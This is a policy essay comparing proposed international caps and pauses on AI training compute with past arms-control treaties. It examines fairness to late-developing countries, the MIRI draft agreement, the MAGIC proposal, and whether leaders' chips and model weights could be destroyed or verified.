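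| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

Someone could cheat by secretly joining six sets of 16 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of under 100 chips could be quite difficult to find, and they suggest the limit might have to come down from 16 chips to eight.

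### What a university, a mid-sized state and a frontier company could still do

A well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s, according to MIRI. Under the treaty, it could keep its chips on campus, train models with up to 10²² FLOP without approval, and download and study the open models. Even without a treaty, it could not reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a reasonable time. The research rules would affect it far more than the limits on chips and training. A doctoral student could work on AI that reads X-rays but perhaps not on a more efficient way to train language models, and a professor who taught a prohibited technique would be breaking the law. Scher and colleagues hope to spare other fields almost entirely, but accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

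A mid-sized state could buy 1,000 H100s for a national computing centre for about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. Without a treaty, a 90-day training run on those chips would use about twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that came close to the 2025 frontier. Under the agreement, the state would have to stop the run after 12 days. It could still train a model of up to 10²⁴ FLOP for its own language or health service, if both inspectors approved. It could also run DeepSeek-R1 and adapt it with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. That would probably be enough for most public services, but the agreement would prevent the state from building a model to compete with American and Chinese ones, which it would otherwise have had the means to do.

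A frontier company with 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in three hours, and the agreement's limit on post-training an old model in 17 minutes. Its remaining chips would be useful mainly for running models. It could still sell access to its existing models, including those far above the cap, and build specialised products. The technical body may also authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Like the CWC's permitted purposes, these exceptions depend on what the work is for, not which country does it, although the American and Chinese governments could each veto an exception.

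Letting old models run is safe only if they cannot do much to help build new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then. If legal models can do AI research, a treaty has to control their use as well as their training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive than controlling training alone.

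### A cap, a pause and a ban on superintelligence

Supporters of AI limits use "cap", "pause" and "ban" loosely, but the three would affect late developers differently. A compute cap does not stop algorithmic progress. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, which makes it a universal pause. It would last until certain conditions were met. They suggest these might be years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, expert agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. They think this could take decades.

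A ban on superintelligence itself forbids a result. A statement opened for signature in October 2025 called for such a ban until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, had signed it by the end of the year. Scher and colleagues present their proposed agreement as one way to implement that ban, but a person could sign the statement and still reject a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

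Of the three, the ban on superintelligence alone is the most favorable to late developers. Every country could train larger models until they came close to superintelligence, so those behind could catch up with those ahead. A cap below the frontier would stop late developers at a level the leaders passed years ago. But nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, and a government that waited for clear signs might act too late. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low for this reason. A lower threshold gives a wider safety margin but stops other countries further below the leaders.

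### Who trains above the line

The best argument that a universal cap would be fair is that the same rule would make frontier companies give up by far the most, and nearly all of them are in two countries. Without the cap, the frontier company in the table above could use nearly 800 times the capped amount in a 90-day run, the mid-sized state about eight times and the university an eighth.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, attributes more than half of known large-scale models to the United States and a quarter to China. By September 2025 it had counted about 320 American and 170 Chinese models, along with 45 from the European Union and 42 from Britain, and China's share had been growing. These figures include many models that would be legal with permission, because "large-scale" here means trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the cap. Training such a model costs hundreds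 of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*.

AI training is even more concentrated in a few countries when measured by total compute than by number of models, because the largest runs count for more. Using Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total. The calculation leaves out models with no compute estimate, but these would have to be very large and come from other countries to change this result.

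On these figures, an AI cap looks much more like the CWC than the NPT. Like the duty to destroy chemical weapons, it would fall mainly on two countries. Russia and the United States already saw little value in their chemical weapons, but the United States and China would be giving up something they value, since their companies are training larger models as fast as they can. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. It is therefore hard to see a cap as a way for the leading countries to keep others from catching up, since it would mainly stop their own progress.

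The argument is good for the first years of a cap but weakens with time. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP restricts a country more when that country can spend more on chips. Over several decades, many countries that could not reach the limit today would become able to, and the limit would then mainly restrict them. The argument also covers only the training that each country gives up, but a company that stops when its rivals do still has whatever it built before.

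### One exempt laboratory

Some of the cap's early supporters wanted an exception to it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that a single international institution do all the world's advanced AI research while a moratorium capped everyone else's training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, cut off from the internet and among the most secure places on Earth. Its researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe, and move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. The first products would be scientific, such as medical discoveries.

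An exemption for MAGIC would bring back a right that the treaty denies to everyone else. Unlike under the NPT, no country would hold that right in its own name, but only some countries would have people working inside the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this. For security, they want broad participation in the moratorium but "narrow participation in the most advanced research", with staff selected for expertise, security and, as far as possible, international representation. Few people have the expertise. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A laboratory that hired for experience would therefore hire mostly from the countries that already lead in AI.

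MAGIC would also set the compute cap for everyone else. Miotti's *Taking control* gives it that job because new techniques keep making AI more powerful at a given level of compute, so the thresholds would need updating. The only legal developer of advanced AI would therefore set the limit on all its possible competitors. A country outside the laboratory would have to trust its claim that a lower cap was necessary.

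Hausenloy and colleagues have three answers. First, membership would be open to every country, and the founding states would have to make a credible promise of this early on. Second, members would share the benefits equitably, which is feasible for scientific discoveries because sharing them with one more country costs almost nothing. Third, the arrangement should be compared with the present, when a few companies develop the technology behind closed doors and most governments have no influence.

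The last answer is the strongest, since a developing country with one vote in MAGIC would have more say there than it has over OpenAI. The NPT made a similar promise of benefits, offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and it did not satisfy India. A cancer drug is easy enough to share, but the paper also expects MAGIC's later systems to automate a large part of the economy, and it has no formula for dividing those profits. It cites as one precedent TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, and credits it with giving poorer countries access to medicines. TRIPS is an odd choice because it obliges its members to protect drug patents, and poorer countries had to campaign for clear permission to override them.

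Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for a different reason. They argue that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so a training run that is too dangerous for a company is also too dangerous for MAGIC. A rule without exemptions is also the simplest to defend as fair, because a government can more easily accept a ban that applies to everyone than one that exempts those proposing it. Neither draft treaty exempts any laboratory from its main prohibition, but neither permanently rules out an exemption. Miotti's draft provides for talks on an agency that would study highly powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt.

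More recent plans for a shared laboratory would include fewer countries. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, focuses on a coalition of democratic countries that includes the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* rates such a coalition as more feasible than a UN project, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. If such a coalition ran the only exempt laboratory, the treaty would once again divide states into those that may have the technology and those that may not.

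## Who stays ahead when training stops

Even if no laboratory were exempt, a compute cap would let companies keep everything they had built before it took effect. Under the MIRI thresholds, a country whose companies had already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep running it, while a country without such a model could not train past 10²⁴. The same rule would apply to both, but the first country would have a model that the second could not lawfully make, only because the first trained it before the cap. The NPT's 1967 cut-off has much the same effect, though it also confers a legal status on the countries that met it.

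### What a leader keeps

A frontier company has chips, trained models, methods, engineers and customers. Some of these would lose value during a halt and others would gain it.

Trained models do not wear out, but they now go out of date within months because rivals release better ones, so a company that wants to stay ahead has to keep paying for new training runs. During a halt, the leading company could stop paying for them and still be ahead. How long its lead lasts depends on whether others may lawfully train an equally good model, which a compute cap would eventually allow but a universal pause would not.

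When training stops, a lead in chips may matter more than a lead in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of AI computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. It adds that even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models. Most of the rest would stay legal under a cap. Chips fail and age, so a lead in chips survives a long halt only if the owner can replace them, which favours whoever controls chipmaking. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML has built. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will need many years to catch up.

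Methods are harder to hold on to. A leading company knows which techniques worked and which failed. Some of this knowledge spreads when staff publish or change jobs. Other developers could rediscover the rest under a compute cap, but a pause that restricted research would make it illegal to try.

Engineers' skills would probably decay fastest. Over ten years without training a large model, people get out of practice, move to other work or retire. A rich company could slow the loss by keeping them busy with permitted projects. Indian critics of the nuclear test ban complained that it would likewise leave every weapons laboratory open and its scientists at work.

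A halt might even help leading developers keep their customers, since they would still be selling existing models and people would still tend to stay with a familiar product. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation carried by EconoTimes, suggests that a pause would let overstretched laboratories turn to profits and recover what they spent on training.

### India and the test ban

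The nuclear powers kept comparable assets from their past tests when they agreed to stop testing in 1996. India had wanted a test ban for longer than any other country. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in 1954, and in 1993 India co-sponsored the UN resolution that started negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Kazi (2014) counts 2,048 nuclear explosions up to September 1996. India had conducted only one of them, a test of a fairly small device in 1974.

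Two of the five nuclear-weapon states kept testing during the talks. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China carried out four between May 1995 and the end of July 1996, a few weeks before the negotiations ended. Both countries then backed the treaty.

India's ambassador, Prakash Shah, objected to the nuclear test ban treaty at the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996). He said the nuclear-weapon states had agreed to a ban only after learning to develop and refine their weapons without explosions. They could run computer simulations on data from earlier tests, use lasers to ignite nuclear fuel, and carry out "sub-critical" tests, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Shah argued that these techniques could lead to a new generation of weapons, and that the treaty would perpetuate "a discriminatory status quo".

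India wanted the freeze to be a first step toward disarmament. It asked for a ban on all nuclear weapon tests, including those in laboratories, and a binding commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period, whose length it was willing to negotiate. The nuclear powers accepted neither. India announced on 20 June that it would not sign, and eight days later a new draft made the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by 44 named states, including India. In August India blocked the text in Geneva. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September, but the treaty has never entered into force.

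India ratified the CWC in the same fortnight. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Shah cited this to reporters as a reason to be optimistic about nuclear disarmament. The CWC and the test ban both impose the same duties on every party, so equal wording cannot explain why India accepted one and refused the other. India probably did so both because the CWC made possessors give up their weapons, which the test ban did not, and because it cared far more about its nuclear option than about its chemical stockpile.

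American officials believed only the second. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the US ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban just to keep its nuclear option. India's foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, had more or less said so in July, when he told parliament that India could not let anyone restrict its option while other countries refused to eliminate their arsenals (Lok Sabha, *Discussion Under Rule 193*, 1996). India also had technical reasons to want more tests, since it had little data for designing a hydrogen bomb or a warhead small enough for a missile. After its five tests in May 1998, India declared the planned series complete. SIPRI (2010), the Stockholm peace research institute, expected it to keep a voluntary moratorium without ratifying the treaty. India therefore stopped testing once it had more data of its own, which fits Ledogar's suspicion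 but also suggests that India had been right about the data's value.

A better reply to India is that the ban also restrained the leading nuclear powers. John Holum, head of the American arms control agency, argued that maintaining old designs was very different from developing new ones with confidence, and that the United States would have to abandon or severely limit several projects, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Eric Arnett of SIPRI agreed that the treaty had an important effect on established arsenals, though by then improvements in missiles and other delivery systems mattered more than improvements in warheads. Mexico would have preferred to ban every kind of test but thought such a ban would be difficult or impossible to verify.

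India's prediction about simulation was nonetheless accurate. *CTBT remains an elusive goal*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes how the United States maintains its weapons with laboratory work and computer models, which it checks against old test results. The nuclear powers gave up some ability to invent new weapons but could still rely on the ones they had.

Some governments shared India's complaints about the test-ban treaty and supported it anyway. Malaysia called it flawed but did not accept the flaws as an excuse for pursuing nuclear ambitions. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, also thought it too narrow but valued its restraint on new weapons, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). Akram accused India of hypocrisy because it had rejected regional limits, saying it would accept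 only global ones that bound the nuclear powers, and had now rejected a global one. Pakistan voted for the treaty in New York but has never signed it.

An AI company's records of past training runs resemble nuclear test data, because they would help the company improve its models by permitted means and train the next one quickly if the rules changed. But the leaders in AI would keep more than the nuclear powers did, because they could sell access to their old models every day, while governments hope never to use their warheads.

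### Pakistan and the fissile material talks

Pakistan later applied India's argument to another freeze. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to end its production for weapons, usually called the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT). In 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a programme of work that centred on negotiating this treaty. The programme used an older negotiating mandate, which left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. Pakistan then withheld its consent to carrying out the programme, and the negotiations have still not begun.

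Pakistan opposes a fissile material cut-off treaty because India has a greater capacity to produce the material and, since a 2005 deal with the United States, better access to foreign nuclear supplies. According to the newspaper Dawn, the Pakistani diplomat Raza Bashir Tarar told the UN that a cut-off would "permanently freeze a strategic disadvantage". In a 2025 statement, Pakistan extended the complaint to the treaty's other supporters, calling such proposals "cost-free" for them.

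Good evidence supports that last charge. According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani think tank, the United States has pointed out that China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. The other four have stopped because they have plenty. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said at a UN press conference in 1996 that the nuclear powers had halted production because there was "already too much material floating around". A treaty would mostly commit those four to what they already do, but Pakistan, which is still producing the material, would have to stop.

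Pakistan has put existing stocks at "several metric tonnes" in one statement and at thousands of tons in another. Either amount is enough for thousands more weapons, so the exact figure matters less to the argument than Pakistan's statements imply. Pakistan has made a counter-proposal for a treaty covering existing stocks as well as future production. Like India in 1996, it asked for a rollback rather than a freeze.

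Western delegates blame Pakistan for the deadlock. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, replied in another report by Dawn that the conference had also failed to agree on nuclear disarmament and on guarantees to states without nuclear weapons, failures for which Pakistan was hardly responsible. That is a fair point about the conference, but it does not answer the case for a cut-off. Not all of the treaty's supporters have stockpiles, either. The United Nations lists twelve "friends" of the treaty, including Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and the Philippines as well as the United States, Britain and France. A country that has no nuclear weapons and no plans to build them has good reason to want fewer new ones, whichever country is ahead.

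It is harder to say whether Pakistan gains anything by refusing a cut-off, which would have bound India too. If India can make fissile material faster, each year without a treaty could widen the gap Pakistan complains of. Pakistan seems to have judged that a few more years of its own production mattered more than a limit on India's, perhaps because a country with a smaller arsenal needs only enough weapons to deter. Refusing has done little harm to its standing in Geneva. *Pakistan Assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced that the country would preside over the end of the 2026 session and guide the negotiation of the annual report.

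### How long a newcomer would need

For AI it is possible to estimate how long the leaders' models would stay ahead. Suppose that the best existing model used F operations of training compute, that the cap is C, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor g each year. After t years, a training run at the cap is worth as much as C × gᵗ operations would have been on the starting date. A newcomer matches the old model when C × gᵗ = F, which gives

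t = ln(F/C) ÷ ln(g)

If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the best existing model was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, F/C is 100. If g is 3, the wait t is ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or 4.2 years. The table gives the wait in years for other values.

| Compute of the best existing model | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
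| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 17.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Neither F nor g is known precisely. Scher and colleagues warn that training compute can be estimated confidently for only some models, because companies publish so little. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. A company with 100,000 H100 chips could use nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in a 90-day run, so the two bottom rows are a reasonable range for a large developer, though companies with more chips may be beyond it. At g = 3, each further tenfold increase in F adds 2.1 years.

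Scher and colleagues cite the estimate g = 3, which comes from years when developers could use as much compute as they could afford. A cap might slow the improvement of methods, since researchers could no longer test ideas on very large models. But AI might speed it up. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for Forethought, observes that AI has become increasingly useful in AI research. The true value of g could therefore lie well outside the range in the table.

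If the treaty also bans research on methods, as a universal pause would, g is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the newcomer never catches up. The same happens if the parties keep lowering the cap as methods improve, which Miotti expected them to do. A cap that falls threefold a year cancels a threefold yearly gain.

Fairness and safety conflict here. By the time a newcomer can match the old frontier by training at the cap, the leader can too, and soon afterwards everyone can lawfully surpass that frontier. Newcomers can therefore close the gap in models under a fixed cap only once the cap no longer holds AI at its old level. A limit that does hold AI at that level also keeps newcomers below it.

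The formula leaves out several things that would change the wait:

- Leaders can improve an old model without retraining it from scratch. If better post-training and prompting made it perform like a model with ten times the compute, the newcomer would need another 2.1 years at g = 3. The MIRI limit on post-training would prevent some of this.
- Newcomers may learn of new methods late. A year's delay adds a year.
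- Newcomers can copy, which shortens the wait and might remove it.
- Two models that match on average may differ a great deal on particular tasks.
- A country with equal models and a ninth of the chips can run only about a ninth as many copies.

### Whether those behind would gain from a halt

Supporters of a halt can answer that the race is worse for countries that are behind. A country with more chips can run more experiments and put more AI systems to work on research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, a halt would stop the gap between them from growing.

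The evidence so far does not clearly support this for China. Finke assumes a steady American lead of about seven months. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites a Stanford report of a 2.7% performance gap. The article also quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thinks American companies want others to slow down because staying ahead has become harder. If training stopped, a country that was seven months behind and gaining would lose its chance to catch up. A country with no frontier developer has much less chance of catching up and more reason to fear falling further behind, so a halt might suit Kenya better than China.

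Open models are a stronger answer to the charge of unfairness. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis which found that two Chinese models from summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier and were free to download. A newcomer that can download a model does not have to wait 4.2 years to train one. It can also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Parrack warns Americans that China could erase much or all of their lead "overnight" through distillation, stolen weights or copied secrets. A copy would also keep its value during a halt, because no new frontier model would replace the original.

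How much followers gain from this depends on whether leaders let them copy. Parrack wants the United States to use a slowdown to secure its laboratories against theft. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down, and for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese laboratories. Anthropic has also argued, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. These measures all have security reasons, but if a treaty stops followers from training large models and the leaders stop them from copying, followers will have only open models to rely on, and companies can stop releasing those.

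Leaders would also give up the gains they expect from their next models. This makes an AI halt different from the fissile material cut-off, since four of the nuclear powers had already stopped production. AI progress has not slowed down, although an article in The Conversation suggests that a pause might be a convenient excuse for a plateau. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would lose the United States its edge over China. The American government would probably be keener on a freeze if it simply benefited the leading country.

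Parrack's advice suggests that a halt in training would favour the United States. Parrack argues that the country can slow its research safely because its real advantage is having nine times China's compute, not a few months' lead in models. Parrack has in mind an American slowdown in which companies could still deploy AI, but the argument would also apply to a universal cap that left the chips where they are. Such a cap would preserve an existing lead, as India complained in 1996 that the nuclear test ban treaty did. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, expects China to want one anyway if a treaty binds everyone and is enforced well enough. That could be true, since a government may prefer second place in a safe world to a race it might lose, but China would then be joining for the sake of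 safety, not because the treaty treated it equally.

### When a pause ends

A pause that ends, or breaks down, starts a new race, and chips would largely decide who leads it. Companies can switch chips from serving customers to training. At the rate of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100, the first large runs would take this long:

| H100 chips | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
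| 1,000 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

In four months the large company could use 100 times as much compute as the mid-sized state. At g = 3, that is worth 4.2 years of progress in methods. If the United States and China each put the same share of their chips into a single run, America's ninefold advantage would be worth two years, because nine is three squared. Its lead in models today is about seven months. Two years is a rough upper estimate, since countries do not pool their chips like this and Chinese developers have done well with less compute. But if both countries started again from equal models, China could end up further behind than it is now.

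If training methods kept improving during a halt, AI capabilities would advance more abruptly in the race that followed. If methods became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after five years a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP using the old methods, a 243-fold gain. Everyone who knew the new methods would gain by the same factor, but those with more chips would still have more effective compute. A ban on research would prevent most of this gain but would not remove the difference in chips.

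How a pause ends therefore matters to late developers, but few people have written about it. Finke found that none of the major arms and environmental treaties in a survey set out conditions for ending the treaty entirely. A fixed expiry date is simple and easy to verify, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing, and the companies with the most chips and the largest data centres could prepare the most. A similar rush can happen before a freeze begins, as the French and Chinese nuclear tests of 1995 and 1996 showed.

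Finke prefers raising the cap in steps, which would help a mid-sized state for a while. With 1,000 chips, the state could reach a new cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in four months and so stay level with the largest companies, but it would need three years to reach the next cap of 10²⁶.

Finke recommends that a country wanting to leave early give four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre so far. The notice is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that has bought enough chips to train at the limit. This is a sensible precaution against a dangerous outsider, but it also protects the lead of members that already have data centres. A poorer member could do little with four months' notice of an American withdrawal, since a very large data centre takes about a year to build even on the fastest current plans.

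Leaders do not stay ahead in every kind of collapse. If some countries stop training and others continue, those that continue catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A follower that trained in secret could therefore overtake companies that complied. This gives the leaders a strong interest in inspection, and gives everyone else a reason to ask what the leaders would do with their chips if they discovered cheating.

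Who leads after a halt also depends on how long it lasts. After a year or two, companies would still have their chips and most of their engineers, and would restart in roughly the order in which they stopped. After twenty years, the engineers would have retired and the chips would be scrap. The advantage would then belong to whoever could make new chips, which might include China if the treaty had left it free to develop its own chipmaking. The MIRI agreement would also slow this kind of catching up by restricting research into better chips.

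## Whether existing models and chips could be given up

The CWC dealt with the head start of states that had chemical weapons by requiring them to destroy those weapons. To do the same for AI, negotiators could ask the leading countries to delete their models, scrap their chips or stop running them. They could also ask these countries to share control of their models or give every country a copy.

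### What counts as destroyed

Under the CWC, a possessor must destroy its chemical agent in an "essentially irreversible" way. In *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024), John Walker, a former head of arms control research at the British Foreign Office, writes that the negotiators probably meant breaking the chemical bonds that make the agent toxic, for example by burning it. Someone could in principle recover the arsenic from destroyed lewisite, a blistering agent, and use it to make more, but it would be easier to make it from scratch.

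A deleted AI model meets that standard only if no copy survives, and models are easy to copy. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Chips are more like chemical weapons, because an owner who hands one over no longer has it.

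| | Nerve agent | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner copy it? | No | Yes, in minutes | No |
| What can inspectors watch? | The burning of the agent and the scrapping of shells | The deletion of the copies they know about | The crushing of numbered chips |
| What is left if the owner hides 1%? | 1% of the stock | The whole model | 1% of the computing power |
| What does starting afresh take? | Ingredients and a chemical plant | A new training run | New chips from a few specialised factories |

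If Russia had hidden 1% of its 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent, it would have kept 400 tonnes, a serious violation but a small part of the original threat. But a company that kept one of a hundred copies of a model would retain all of the model's capabilities and lose only the right to use it openly.

### Deleting the weights

The owners of large models would lose a great deal by deleting them. Each developer would declare every model trained above the cap, and inspectors would watch its staff erase the files. This would end most commercial use, because a company could not easily hide a model that it sold to millions of customers. A laboratory or an intelligence agency could still keep a copy for its own research.

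Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that weights are difficult to identify because an owner may disguise them. An encrypted model looks like any other encrypted file, so inspectors would have to examine all of a company's storage and any drive that an employee had ever taken home.

Better monitoring could control model copies made after it is installed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of what it trained. They think this is one to five years away. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable that leaves a data centre. The taps would fingerprint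 all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. But neither method can find a copy taken out of the building before the equipment was installed, and the cable taps would miss one that somebody carried out by hand.

Published models cannot be recalled, as Scher and colleagues accept. A deletion order would therefore leave law-abiding companies with nothing better than the best open models, which anyone could download. This would put everyone on a roughly equal footing, since the best open models of summer 2026 came close to the best American ones. However, the order would reward anyone who secretly kept a better model, because honest companies would have deleted theirs.

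### Scrapping the chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium and know where each one is. It argues that this is possible because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical.

The MIRI agreement already contains most of the procedure for destroying chips. Each party would give the agreement's technical body a register of its larger clusters, listing the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission. Scher and colleagues wrote these rules mainly to keep track of discarded chips, but inspectors could use them to dispose of an entire data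 centre. The CWC has a very similar sequence of declaring, counting, destroying and certifying.

Finding the chips would be harder than destroying them. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A government that hid 1,000 chips could soon reach the cap but would need three years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could therefore miss a few chips without the whole rollback failing, which is not true of model weights.

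The main safety benefit would be a longer breakout time, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines as the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited activity. Today a company with 100,000 H100s could do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. If the world dismantled its chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give other governments much longer to intervene. This is a rough judgement, and Barnett and Scher list the breakout times for secret chipmaking and covert data centres among the open research questions.

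The decade also depends on stopping research into training methods. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a result that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP would take 1.7 × 10²² after ten years, which sixteen H100s could perform in 12 days. Methods might not keep improving that fast for so long, but if they did, scrapping large clusters would achieve little.

Dismantling the industry would impose costs well beyond the United States and China. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips come from a process that probably only two or three factories support, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory they need. Some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips. Governments would probably rather convert such factories than close them, and the CWC allowed states to convert some of their chemical weapons plants to civilian work.

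According to John Walker, inspectors had extensive access to the converted chemical plants for ten years, after which the OPCW's Executive Council was to decide what further checks to make. Russia objected to any further checks, and in 2012 the members compromised on at least one more inspection and five more years of monitoring. A converted chip factory would need inspectors for as long as the ban lasted, since it could presumably return to making AI chips much faster than a country could build a new factory.

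A slower way to get rid of chips would be to stop making them, which Scher and colleagues consider as a fallback in case monitoring production proves infeasible. AI chips typically last only a few years, so existing stocks would dwindle without being destroyed. But countries with chips could use them until they failed, while late developers could not buy any, so the two groups would be equal only after the existing chips wore out.

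### Why the MIRI agreement leaves both in use

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips but decided against it. They believe inspectors can track chips and check how they are used, so they doubt that the longer breakout time gained by destroying them would justify losing every service that runs on them. They also hope access to supervised chips would encourage countries to join. They leave existing models in use for similar reasons, and they saw no obvious sign in 2025 that these models could do much to advance superintelligence. They call their plan a balance between political viability and effectiveness, but admit it may not be the best one.

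These are sensible reasons for a treaty whose only purpose is to prevent superintelligence. They do not address a late developer's wish for the leaders to give up their advantage, because the plan achieves its purpose whether or not they do. The argument for leaving chips alone also holds only if inspectors can tell permitted work from prohibited work.

### Switching models off

Powering down a data centre is the easiest kind of disarmament to check, because the site stops drawing power and on-site inspectors can confirm that it stays off. It is also the easiest to reverse, since the owner keeps the chips and models and could restart them quickly after expelling the inspectors.

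Negotiators could instead allow some uses of existing models and forbid others, such as AI research. This would be much harder to check. Training needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could prevent training by insisting on slow cables. But a finished model can run over slow cables whether it is answering a doctor's questions or designing a better AI, so inspectors would have to look at what people asked the model to do. AI companies already do this to catch customers who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are not sure how thorough the companies are.

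A ban on running open models would also miss small clusters. The 16 H100s that an owner could keep unmonitored under the MIRI agreement have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is more than enough to hold a model with a trillion weights. To enforce the ban, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

Switching models off would affect the companies that make them roughly equally, but it would also take the models away from countries that have no AI companies and only want to use AI. What LaForge calls "missed use", in which farms and clinics go without AI, would become the norm.

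### Sharing the keys

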